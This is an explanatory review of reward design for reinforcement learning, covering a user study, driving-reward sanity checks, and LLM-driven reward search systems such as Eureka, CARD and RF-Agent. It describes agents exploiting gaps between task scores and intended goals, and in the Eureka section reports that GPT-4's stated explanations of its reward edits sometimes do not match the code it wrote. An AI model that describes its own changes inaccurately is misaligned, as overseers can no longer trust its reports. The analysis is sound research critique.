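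The 68% figure probably overstates the problem. For a reward to count as "clearly better", a difference of 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes with any one of the three algorithms was enough, which is an average of 4 steps per 200-step episode. By definition, overfitting also requires the final reward to do better with the algorithm that the participant had chosen, but the test left that algorithm out.

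### Why participant P25's agent would only drink

Participant P25 explained their reward as a ranking of the agent's states: neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1), followed by hungry but not thirsty (0.3), thirsty but not hungry (−0.35), and both hungry and thirsty (−1). Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks reasonable.

A rough calculation that ignores discounting shows why. It assumes that the food is 9 steps from the water, the longest distance on the 4 × 4 grid, and that thirst returns 10 steps after a drink, which is the average.

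- The agent walks to the food, hungry but not thirsty: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7.
- It has time for one step of eating: 1.0.
- It becomes thirsty and walks back. The first step earns −0.35, because the agent has only just eaten, and the other eight earn −1 each: −8.35.

The trip takes 19 steps and earns −4.65. An agent that stays at the water, hungry throughout and thirsty on one step in ten, earns 0.17 per step on average, or about 3.2 over 19 steps. If the food is only 3 steps away, the agent can eat for 7 steps, and the trip earns about 5.6 over 13 steps, compared with 2.2 for staying at the water. On these figures, the reward works only when the food is near.

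P25 had graded each state on its own, but the algorithm adds up the grades over time. The bonus for being hungry but not thirsty works like the step bonus in the key puzzle. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants judged how good states were in this way, while 30% mentioned at some point that rewards accumulate. They think participants designed invalid rewards mainly because they neglected accumulation.

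Knowing that the agent could accumulate reward did not always help participants avoid faulty reward functions. Participant P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23's reward function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], gives 0.5 for that state and fails when food and water are in opposite corners.

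Half of the participants named a specific error before at least one of their revisions. P5, for example, noticed that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty penalised the agent for walking back to the water. Others chose some of their reward values arbitrarily.

These results come from a single toy environment and one-hour sessions, and more time might have led to better rewards. But participants had only four numbers to set and could see the true objective on a graph, whereas many real tasks have no agreed measure of success. The percentages also cover only the submitted rewards. Without the same figures for first drafts, readers can't tell whether revising helped, though the rewards were often still wrong after an hour of it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* cites the study as a reason to doubt that human intuitions about revising rewards will work in automated loops.

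### Rewards for self-driving cars

Research on driving offers rewards that specialists tuned for their own projects and then published. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten of them closely, mostly in correspondence with the people who wrote them. They applied eight sanity checks, several of which need only the reward and some arithmetic. Six of the checks gave these results:

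| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward contain shaping? | Clearly in 13 of 19 papers |
| Does it rank a crash below staying parked? | 2 of 9 do |
| Does it demand safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's? | 0 of 9 do |
| Did trained agents exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases, one subtle case |
| Did the designers use trial and error? | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Does the paper specify the problem fully? | 1 of 10 does |

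The other two checks look for outcomes that the reward counts twice and outcomes that it omits, such as passenger comfort. In the journal version of the review, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) treat an omitted outcome as a definite fault, no longer just a warning.

The second check compares a drive that goes well until a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. People would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a simple example. If each stretch of progress earns 1 and a crash subtracts 1, a car that completes four stretches and then crashes has a return of 3, while the parked car has 0.

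A designer who watches rollouts may never notice this fault, because a successful drive still earns the most reward and an agent that learns to drive well will behave as intended. The fault matters when the agent cannot drive safely, perhaps in a storm, and should stay where it is. The designer could find it in a minute by comparing two imagined drives, without training an agent.

The third check measures how much risk a reward accepts. Suppose a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash halfway −50. Setting out with a probability p of success is exactly as good as staying parked if

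10p − 50(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 5/6. Under this reward, driving is worthwhile as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Knox and colleagues converted such thresholds into kilometres per collision and compared them with American accident statistics. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would approve of a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

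With a higher collision penalty, an agent that drives badly at first may learn that the safest choice is never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or with a low penalty that rises to its proper value as the driving improves. The second option is temporary reward shaping, so training still ends on the intended reward.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reports no driving agent that exploited a blatant loophole, such as circling to collect progress rewards. Its explanation is that designers working by trial and error would have seen such behaviour and changed the reward. Subtle loopholes can survive because they limit performance without ruining it. In another paper, a reward for staying near the centre of the track kept a racing car from taking the best line through bends.

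This account is plausible, and it fits the Hungry Thirsty results, in which rewards that worked in the easy layout often failed in the hard one. But Knox and colleagues offer it as a conjecture, and they had no rewards designed in another way for comparison. Researchers are also unlikely to publish a reward function that fails blatantly, such as one that makes a car drive in circles, so these failures would be missing from the sample however the rewards were designed.

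The driving review accepts trial and error when a designer uses it to tune a shaping term that is separate from the true reward, or to correct the reward after an agent's behaviour has changed the designer's idea of the task. Booth and colleagues likewise recommend writing the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then check the second version against the first, which stays fixed. None of the eight shaped rewards that the driving review examined closely kept the two separate.

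### Tools for comparing rewards

Comparing pairs of trajectories by hand soon becomes tedious. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, the program ranks them again by their return under the proposed reward, and a version of Kendall's τ measures the agreement:

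σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The designer doesn't need a formula for the true objective and doesn't have to train an agent. Adding a potential-based reward leaves the score unchanged if the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

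The driving example has returns of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option, a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, has an expected return of 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank them the other way round. The reward and people agree on the other five pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. That may look like a decent score because the coefficient counts all disagreements equally, even when one is over whether a one-in-ten chance of crashing is acceptable.

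The researchers tested the coefficient by asking 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Participants always had a ranking of 12 trajectories, with videos. Without the coefficient, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. With it, they were right 93% of the time, or 95% if they also had a plot of the two rankings. The ranking came from the true objective, which stood in for an expert, so the test does not show what happens when the expert makes mistakes. Participants had the relevant information even without the coefficient, but most could not work out from it which trajectories a reward would favour, which fits the finding that designers neglect accumulation.

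In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad. All of them could see each trajectory's return and which trajectory in each pair an expert preferred, and six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group.

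The difference is barely significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test), and the groups are tiny. The standard error in the group without the coefficient was also 20 points, which is possible only if one of its five members succeeded nearly always and the other four almost never. The coefficient hardly reduced the number of adjustments, which averaged 44 with it and 50 without. Participants trained no agents during the session, so they revised their reward functions against a fixed set of judgements and never saw what a new agent would do.

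That step matters because the coefficient covers only ranked trajectories, and a newly trained agent may do something that appears in none of them. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting widely differing trajectories, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the gridworld Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200, but a gridworld allows far fewer kinds of behaviour than driving on a road.

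In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose replacing most of the trial and error with a fixed procedure. The designer asks why each objective matters until only basic ones remain, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", and then finds measurable outcomes for them. An algorithm selects a set of outcomes that takes few resources to measure and accounts for the rest. The designer then answers questions about pairs of invented trajectories, and each answer rules out some possible weights. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of outcomes. Because the trajectories are invented, the questions can include cases that no agent has produced, such as the parked car. The procedure still depends on the designer to list every objective that matters and to find outcomes that an agent cannot game. Shi and Knox present the method and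 its theory, and leave a trial with real designers to future work.

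## How Eureka revises reward code, and what its results show

Eureka, a system that Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries up to 400 rewards for a single task, compared with about four per participant in the Hungry Thirsty study. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 writes all of Eureka's rewards, and nobody intervenes between the first draft and the final reward.

### One search, step by step

The user gives Eureka a short description of the task (for example, to make a humanoid robot run as fast as possible), the environment's source code and a task score.

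1. Read the environment. A script cuts the source code down to the part that computes the agent's observations, leaving out any existing reward. GPT-4 can then see which quantities a reward could use, such as the height of the torso or the angle of a joint.
2. Write 16 rewards. The prompt asks for a Python function that returns the total reward and a separate list of its terms. It gives general tips on formatting and scaling, with no example reward and no template for the task. Some of the programs crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. Even if four programs in five crashed, all 16 would fail only about 3% of the time.
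3. Train. Each working reward gets one agent, which learns by PPO with the benchmark's standard settings.
4. Select. The reward whose agent has the highest task score wins the round.
5. Revise. A new prompt shows GPT-4 the winning code, statistics from its training run and some rules for editing. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions, and the loop returns to step 3.

A search lasts five rounds, with 16 candidate reward functions in each. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches on every task and reported the best, which makes 400 candidates per task, minus those that crash. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics processors, because the simulator runs many copies of the robot in parallel.

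The prompt contains only the latest round's best reward function and its statistics, so GPT-4 has no record of earlier rounds and may bring back a term that has already failed. The program separately stores the best reward function from the whole search, so a bad round can't make the final result worse, but the next round still builds on the best function from that bad round.

### What the model reads between rounds

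Ma and colleagues call the statistics the "reward reflection". It lists the value of every term in the reward at about ten checkpoints during training, with the maximum, mean and minimum. It does the same for the task score and the length of episodes. These are some of the figures that GPT-4 received after the second round of a search on the running humanoid:

| Quantity | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Maximum |
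|---|---|---|---|
| Speed term | 1.05 | 204.21 | 235.50 |
| Posture term | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| Task score | −0.05 | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Episode length | 31.94 | 136.41 | 142.11 |

GPT-4 has to infer what is wrong with the reward from these figures, without a description, picture or recorded trajectory of the robot's behaviour. A steady run and a series of leaps that covered the same ground could produce the same figures. Ma and colleagues suggested that models able to watch video could describe the behaviour, and later systems took up the idea.

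Three rules in the prompt tell GPT-4 how to use the numbers:

- If the success rate stays near zero, rewrite the whole reward.
- If a term hardly changes during training, the algorithm cannot optimise it as written, so rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.
- If one term is much larger than the others, rescale it.

All three rules concern whether the agent can learn from the reward. None instructs GPT-4 to check whether the agent is collecting a reward term in an unintended way. Eureka has no equivalent of the warning that Wang and colleagues built into their loop, which flags a high reward with a low success rate. An agent that circled to collect a bonus would trigger the first rule at most, and GPT-4 would start again without identifying what had gone wrong.

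### Edits and their explanations

GPT-4 writes a few sentences explaining each revision, and Ma and colleagues print several of these explanations beside the code. For the humanoid in the table, the explanation and the code agree. The reward's two terms were the exponential of speed and the exponential of torso height. GPT-4 wrote that the height term had barely changed, and it divided speed by 5 and height by 10 before taking the exponentials. At the same speed and height, the terms would then have been about 2.9 and 1.1 instead of 204 and 3.3. It also added a penalty for energetic movement. The best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

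Other explanations don't match the code. In one task, two robot hands pass an object from palm to palm. The expert's reward was

exp(−10d − 0.2θ),

where d is the object's distance from its target and θ is the error in its orientation. GPT-4 saw that the orientation error was not shrinking. It announced a reward that would be more sensitive to rotation and would treat distance as before. The code it wrote simplifies to

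exp(−12.5d − 0.1θ),

which is half as sensitive to rotation and more sensitive to distance. Success nevertheless rose from 33% to 64%. The task score for this exercise depends only on distance, so weakening the rotation term may have been what helped.

On another task, a single hand turns an object to one target orientation after another. GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast. When the speed ω exceeds 5, the code subtracts exp(−10(ω − 5)). This is nearly 1 just above the threshold but less than 0.0001 at ω = 6, so the agent can avoid the penalty by spinning the object faster. The score rose too, from 9.29 to 10.43.

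These examples are too few to show how often GPT-4 gets an edit wrong. But they show that a revision can succeed for reasons other than the stated one, because the loop keeps whichever of 16 versions scores highest and never checks the explanation. Part of each gain may also be luck, since every score comes from a single training run.

### Scores on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on nine tasks that come with the Isaac Gym simulator, such as balancing a pole and flying a quadcopter, and on 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands. Each task came with a reward written by the researchers who had designed it. To compare results across tasks, they used the normalised score

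(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|.

"Human" is the task score of agents trained on the expert's reward, and "Sparse" is the score of agents trained directly on the task score. A normalised score of 1 means Eureka did as well as the expert.

Eureka matched or beat the expert's reward on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, a total of 24 out of 29, or 83%. In the abstract, Ma and colleagues describe this as outperforming experts on 83% of tasks, although the count includes ties. They also report an average improvement of 52%. To stop a few outliers from dominating this average, they first limited each task's normalised score to between 0 and 3. Large gains on a few tasks still have a large effect, because one task at 3 raises the average as much as twenty tasks at 1.1.

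This result was striking in 2023 for a system without task-specific prompts. An earlier method, in which a language model fills in a template and calls ready-made reward terms, did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks but much worse on the robot hands. Eureka was already ahead after its first round, when both methods had tried 16 rewards.

The comparison with experts is less even. The standard training settings had been tuned to suit the experts' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could search through 400 candidates for one that suited those settings, while the experts' rewards stayed fixed. Nobody knows how many versions the experts tried, though the code for one of their rewards contains many old, disabled terms.

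Eureka also uses the same task score to select its best reward and to evaluate it, so the 83% measures how well the search finds rewards that raise this score. Finding such rewards is the goal of the reward design problem. But if a reward is selected because its agents exploit a gap between the score and the true objective, the exploit will count as an improvement in the final evaluation, even though that evaluation uses five new agents.

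The published scores are also maxima. For each of the five agents, Ma and colleagues took the highest task score among ten checkpoints, then averaged the five maxima. They treated every method alike, but the procedure favours rewards whose agents' scores fluctuate more. If the ten checkpoints varied independently, the best would lie about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, so a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in success rate would add about 15 points to an agent's score, and one of 5 points would add about 8. Checkpoints from a single run are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. The effect probably helps Eureka, because its learning curves on the two-handed tasks were less smooth than those of the experts' rewards. A maximum also hides any collapse late in training, which is when some exploits appear.

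Nearly all the results come from one simulator and one algorithm, so they can't rule out reward overfitting. Some overfitting seems likely, because the search tests every candidate with the same PPO settings. The exception is a humanoid in another simulator, which reached a forward speed of 7.68 with Eureka's reward and 5.92 with the expert's.

### Success without pouring any water

The benchmarks' task scores leave out much of what the task descriptions ask for:

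| Task | What the description asks for | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Hold a kettle and a bucket, and pour water from one into the other | Whether the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket |
| Swinging cup | Hold a cup in both hands and swing it | Whether the cup is within 45° of a target orientation |
| Handover | Throw an object to the other hand, without rolling it | Whether the object is within 0.03 of its target |
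| Humanoid | Run as fast as possible | Distance gained towards the target |

An agent that lifts a level kettle to the edge of the bucket passes the kettle test without pouring anything. The benchmarks' builders chose these measures, and Eureka could use only what they provided. Ma and colleagues did not count unintended behaviours on the 29 tasks, so their results don't show how often agents took such shortcuts.

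The kettle task also contains one of the clearest repairs in the paper. In the expert's reward, once both hands were close to the handles, the agent received an extra 0.5 − 2d, where d is the distance between the spout and the bucket's handle. This term is negative when d is above 0.25, so an agent lost reward for taking hold of both objects while they were far apart. GPT-4 raised the constant from 0.5 to 1, which keeps the term positive at greater distances, and multiplied the whole term by five. Success, as the benchmark defines it, rose from 11% to 91%. Neither version of the reward has a term for water or for tilting the kettle.

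### How much the feedback contributes

Ma and colleagues ran two ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes) to separate the effect of revising reward functions from the effect of generating many of them.

In the first experiment, GPT-4 wrote 32 rewards at once instead of 16 followed by 16 revisions. The best of the 32 did worse than Eureka's best after two rounds, on both sets of tasks. So for the same number of attempts, revising worked better than writing more first drafts, at least over two rounds. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the statistics from the effect of having a good reward to copy, because the revising model is given both.

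The second ablation kept the revisions but reduced the feedback to the task score at each checkpoint. Without the values of the separate terms, the average normalised score on the nine Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, and the loss was larger for the more complex robots. This comparison averaged over independent searches instead of taking the best one, so it better reflects what a typical search gains. The details in the reflection helped GPT-4 write rewards with higher task scores, but the ablation used no other measure, so it doesn't show whether they also helped GPT-4 remove unwanted behaviour.

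Eureka's scores fell when the weaker GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, but they still matched or exceeded the experts' scores on most Isaac tasks.

In another experiment, Eureka began its search from the expert's reward instead of from scratch. On the two-handed tasks that Ma and colleagues selected for this test, the resulting reward did better than both the expert's reward and Eureka's usual one. They suggest that people know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward. The kettle reward fits this explanation, as do the participants in the Hungry Thirsty study who ranked states sensibly but forgot that rewards add up over time.

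### Rewards unlike the experts'

To test whether GPT-4 had merely rediscovered the experts' rewards, Ma and colleagues computed the generated reward and the expert's reward for each step of a training run and correlated them. On the Isaac tasks, most of the correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative, yet the generated reward did much better than the expert's. They take these cases as evidence that Eureka can discover design principles that run against human intuition.

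The two examples printed in the paper support a more modest reading. One, a reward for opening a drawer, has a correlation of −0.30 and a normalised score of 11.98. The reward is the sum of two terms between 0 and 1 for reaching the handle and a third term, exp(20x), where x is how far the drawer is open. At x = 0.39, which the task score counts as a success, the third term is about 2,440. A correlation over such values depends mostly on the steps in which the drawer is wide open, so it reflects little of the rest of the behaviour.

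The other example, with a correlation of −0.26 and a score of 1.45, rewards a hand for turning an object. Its orientation term seems to contain a mistake, though the agent evidently learned anyway. The code computes s = cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the object and its target, and uses the smaller of s and 1 − s as the distance. This distance is 0 both when the object is on target and when it is half a turn away. The simulator can also represent the same orientation with all its signs reversed, which makes s negative, and then the term does favour the target.

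Even if calculated correctly, the step-by-step correlation between two rewards would be weak evidence of whether they describe the same task. Adding a potential-based term to one reward can lower the correlation arbitrarily far without changing which policy is best.

The most publicised result was a simulated hand that spins a pen, which Ma and colleagues describe as the first of its kind. They replaced the cube in an existing hand environment with a pen and used Eureka to find a reward for turning it to random orientations. Once an agent had learned this, they trained it further with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin. This agent completed many spins in a row, while an agent with only the first stage of training and an agent trained on spinning from the start completed none. All three used Eureka's reward, so the comparison shows that the two-stage training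 was necessary. The comparison didn't include a hand-written reward with the same training, and people, rather than Eureka, split the task in two.

### A person's comments instead of statistics

Ma and colleagues recognised that a task score may not capture what people want. The humanoid's score counts only progress, so a fast but unstable gait scores higher than a slower, steadier one. A natural way of running is also hard to express as a formula. They therefore repeated the search on the humanoid, replacing the reward reflection with a person's written comments and using one reward per round instead of 16.

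| Round | Main change to the reward | The person's comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays for forward speed; charges for energy, strained joints and falling | It moves in squat jumps |
| 2 | Adds bonuses for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for jumping | It walks like a duck, with its torso very low |
| 3 | Raises the upright bonus; adds a bonus for height and a penalty for a low torso | It hops on one foot |
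| 4 | Adds penalties for uneven use of the legs and for fast rotation | The penalty for a low torso has disappeared |
| 5 | Restores that penalty | None; this is the final reward |

The second and third rounds are cases of displacement. Each revision fixed the fault the person had described, but the next agent moved forward in another odd way. The automatic reflection would have shown little of this, since all these gaits move the robot forward. In the fourth round, GPT-4 dropped a term from the program it was revising. The person caught this by reading the code, which takes more expertise than describing a gait.

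Some of the new terms did not match GPT-4's descriptions of them. The bonus for alternating legs is the difference between two joint positions at a single moment, so a robot holding still can get as large a bonus as one that is walking. The jumping penalty is meant to detect when both feet are off the ground, but according to the environment code that Ma and colleagues print, it uses two joint forces rather than the force-sensor readings, which come later in the list. The code also sums the penalty over all the simulated robots, so each robot receives the same penalty whatever it does. Yet the person reported that the legs were alternating after this revision. Another term may have caused the change, or the new training run may have happened to produce a different gait, and one agent per round is too few to tell which.

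The researchers then showed 20 students who were not involved in the project a video of the final agent and one of the best agent from the automatic search, in random order. Fifteen preferred the agent trained with comments. If the students had chosen at random, a result at least this favourable would occur about 2% of the time. The preferred agent was about a quarter slower, with a forward speed of 5.58 against 7.53. Every student compared the same two agents, so the vote is much weaker evidence about the method than about those agents, since a second series of comments might have led to a different gait.

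The written task asked for the fastest possible run, and by that measure the students chose the worse agent. They preferred a steadier gait, but neither the description nor the task score included that preference, so the automatic search could not find it.

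## Later automated systems and what their models read

Every automated loop requires choosing what the rollout summary contains and which reward the next round starts from. In Eureka, the summary is a table of training statistics, and each round starts from the best reward of the previous round. Later systems changed either the summary or the choice of starting reward, more often the latter.

### Individual rollouts in the summary

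Averages over many rollouts omit the order of events. If a robot hand drops an object in half its attempts, the reviser can't tell from that average when the drop happens or what the hand was doing just before it.

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites Auto MC-Reward, which Li and colleagues built for the video game Minecraft, as an earlier system that looks at individual trajectories. One language model analyses them and another rewrites the reward. The paper's own system, CARD, has no separate model for analysis. After training, a script picks the rollouts with the highest and lowest return and prints ten moments from each, with the robot's state and the value of every reward term. GPT-4 reads this together with averages like Eureka's. CARD also keeps the whole conversation, so GPT-4 can read its earlier attempts.

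In one example, the summary showed reward hacking by a robot arm that had to pick up a cube and raise it by 0.2 metres. GPT-4's first reward gave 0.5 for each step the arm held the cube and 1 for each step the cube was at the target height. At one checkpoint, the grasping term averaged 77 per 200-step episode, so the arm was holding the cube for about 155 of those steps, but the success rate was zero. GPT-4 concluded that the agent might prefer to grasp the cube without lifting it.

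GPT-4 diagnosed the problem well, but its fix was doubtful. It made the lifting term proportional to height, with a weight of 2, and commented that this would make lifting "more significant than the grasp reward". At 0.2 metres the new term gives 0.4 per step, which is less than the grasping bonus and less than the old term gave at that height. Unlike the old term, however, the new one rewards partial lifts.

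### A test before any training

A training run on these tasks took between half an hour and four hours, so Sun and colleagues added a way to screen out bad rewards first. Their trajectory preference test uses rollouts from earlier rounds, which count as successes or failures according to whether the robot completed the task. The program recomputes the new reward along each rollout and divides by the number of steps. A reward is order-preserving if

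lowest average among successes > highest average among failures.

CARD accepts a reward and trains an agent on it if successful rollouts score higher than failed ones in more than 80% of comparisons. Otherwise, it skips training and shows GPT-4 a successful and a failed rollout with their averages. The test resembles the trajectory alignment coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues, but uses success or failure instead of a person's ranking.

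Sun and colleagues follow one task, Door Unlock, through two revisions. The arm has to turn a lock counter-clockwise.

- In the first revision, GPT-4 read the averages and the two rollouts. It added a term for rotation, changed the weights and deleted an orientation term that it had listed but never implemented. Agents trained on the new reward did no better.
- GPT-4 then received feedback from the preference test, which means that the first revision had failed it. It removed the rotation term, added a large bonus for success and extended the bonus for gripping near the lock. The success rate rose significantly.

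A large success bonus is an easy way to pass the test, because a big enough bonus puts the reward for every success above the reward for every failure, regardless of the other terms. In this case the bonus is itself a proxy, because the code infers success from the lock's position and from the gripper being partly open.

A reward can also pass the test and still be easy to hack. In the key puzzle with a bonus of 0.02 per forward step, solving the puzzle earned 1.4 in 20 steps (0.07 per step), while circling earned 2.0 in 200 steps (0.01 per step). The faulty reward therefore passes, although the agent earns more in total by circling. Sun and colleagues average over steps because a successful episode ends early, and a failed one could otherwise score higher just by lasting longer. But an agent that maximises its total reward can gain by making episodes last longer. The bonus for picking up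 the key would fail the test (0.096 per step for juggling the key, 0.06 for solving the puzzle), but only if the stored rollouts already included an agent that juggled the key.

Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 robot-arm tasks from two benchmarks, Meta-World and ManiSkill2. On every task, it matched or beat Eureka and Text2Reward, a system that can take people's comments on rollouts. It did about as well as or better than the experts' rewards on ten tasks, and clearly better on three. CARD used about 14,000 tokens (the units of text that language models read and write) per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka.

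A third revision raised success on Door Unlock and a sweeping task but lowered it considerably on Handle Press Side and Turn Faucet. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model makes unwanted changes to rewards that already work. CARD has no protection against this, since its published pseudocode returns the last reward GPT-4 wrote without testing it or training on it. The reward they print for the cube task, the result of two revisions, later failed the preference test, averaging −0.82 per step for a successful rollout and −0.08 for a failed one.

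### Searches with a longer memory

One bad round can set back a search like Eureka's. Three systems from 2026 try to prevent this by remembering more.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange all the rewards tried so far in a tree, with each new reward as a child of the one it revises. They kept Eureka's training statistics and changed the rule for choosing which reward to revise. Their rule comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. Starting at the root, the program repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

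q + λ(√(2 log(N + 1)/n) + v).

Here q is a value between 0 and 1 that reflects the task scores of a reward and its descendants. N and n count the visits to the parent and the child, so the square root favours rewards that the search has visited less often. The language model produces the last term, v, by describing how an expert would do the task and rating how well the reward fits that description. This rating could count against a reward that scores well for the wrong reason, but the model bases it on the code and a description of the code, not on rollouts. The weight λ also shrinks towards zero during the search, so by the end the choice depends on task scores alone.

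RF-Agent also addresses a problem that appeared in Eureka, where explanations of rewards didn't match the code. After a reward runs, the model rewrites its description to match what the code does. Removing this step lowered the score by 17% on a task in which a hand turns an object. But a corrected description that Gao and colleagues print still mentions a "smoothness penalty to promote fluid motion". The code computes this penalty as 0.01 times the distance between two hands at a single moment, which does not measure motion.

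*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three roles. The Explorer reads the best reward and one other from the pool, then proposes something different. The Guardian makes cautious changes to the best reward, such as rescaling a term, and the Evolver combines two rewards. Each round produces 16 new rewards, most of them from the Explorer at first and more from the other two later. A new reward enters the pool if its task score beats the lowest one there.

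The scores in the pool can therefore never fall, even though the true quality of its rewards can. If a mediocre reward gets a high score by luck, it stays in the pool until five others score higher, and meanwhile the model keeps building on it. Like Ma and colleagues, Chang and colleagues retrain only the final winner with new seeds.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores a pool of reward modules instead of whole rewards. Each module is a named function with a written description, and a reward is a weighted sum of modules. The language model compares the modules and training results of the latest round with those of the best round so far, and can then add, delete, modify or rewrite individual modules. If every new version scores below the best by more than a set margin, the program restores the previous pool and records the failed attempts for the model to read. Because deletion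 is an explicit operation, the model is less likely to drop a term by accident, as GPT-4 did with the humanoid's penalty for a low torso.

MLREF sets each module's weight partly by the model's judgement and partly by the correlation between the module's value and the task score during training. This correlation could lower the weights of terms that restrain the agent. For example, a robot uses more energy as it learns to run, so an energy penalty becomes more negative while the score rises. The negative correlation then lowers the penalty's weight, even if the designer wanted the penalty. The model's judgement may offset this effect.

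### Averages that depend on one cabinet

All three systems reportedly score better than Eureka on the benchmarks Eureka used. Gao and colleagues tested on 17 tasks, seven from Isaac Gym and ten for two robot hands, and gave every method the same number of rewards to try (80 per task in Isaac Gym and 512 for the hands). Chang and colleagues tested on 14 tasks. Both teams compared their systems with Eureka, the experts' rewards and Revolve. Revolve is an evolutionary method that originally used human feedback, which both teams replaced with automatic feedback.

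Their averages for Isaac Gym use Eureka's normalised score, in which 1 means as good as the expert's reward, but without the cap of 3 that Ma and colleagues applied. One task, opening a cabinet, greatly affects these averages because agents trained on the expert's reward succeed at it only 11% or 12% of the time, so a success rate of 79% counts as nearly 11 times the expert's performance. The last column of this table gives the averages without that task.

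| Experiment | System | Average | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| Chang and colleagues, with Qwen3-Max | R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| | Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |

The order of the systems stays the same, but the gaps become much smaller. R²E's lead over Eureka, for example, shrinks from 1.03 to 0.23.

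Gao and colleagues' other results support the tree search more strongly. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 and Eureka 0.63. On three of the two-handed tasks, including stacking blocks and opening a bottle, Eureka and Revolve reached less than half of the expert's success rate, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded it. Published rewards for these benchmarks may have been in the language models' training data, so the researchers also invented two tasks for a four-legged robot. RF-Agent scored highest on both. On the task of running to a checkpoint and returning, it scored 0.82, Revolve 0.63 and Eureka 0.52.

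Liu and colleagues report that MLREF beat strong baselines, including Eureka and RF-Agent, on 17 tasks from the same two benchmarks, by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation. They also report that the baselines' performance oscillated severely from round to round, while MLREF's stayed stable. Gao and colleagues' progress curves could not show such drops because they plot the best score so far.

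### A proposer that learns from scores

The language model in Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, reads no feedback at all. Their system, DERL, uses a small model with half a billion parameters, the proposer, which gets the same instruction every time. In each round it writes eight rewards. The program trains a policy on each of them and measures its success rate v on validation tasks held back from that training. The proposer is then trained by reinforcement learning, using

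Aᵢ = (vᵢ − mean of v) / standard deviation of v

to make above-average rewards more likely in the next round. What the proposer learns from past trials goes into its weights, not its prompt.

The rewards are short formulas that combine four ready-made signals. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, g₁ is 1 if the agent completes the task. g₂, g₃ and g₄ score the first, middle and last third of the episode on whether each action fits the label the agent gave it, such as planning or exploration.

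Some of the first formulas penalised success, and one of them produced a policy that completed no validation task. By the fourth round such formulas had disappeared, and the mean validation score had risen from 0.44 to 0.87. The scores were less useful for ranking the formulas that worked, because the proposer wrote one formula three times in the fourth round and it scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879.

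The highest score in that round, 0.898, went to

g₁ + g₂g₃/2 − g₄/3,

which had scored 0.859 two rounds earlier. This formula subtracts reward for good steps in the last third of the episode. A success still earns at least 0.67 and a failure at most 0.5, so the agent has no reason to abandon the task. But it does have a reason to be careless towards the end, and the success rate would not show this unless the carelessness caused failures.

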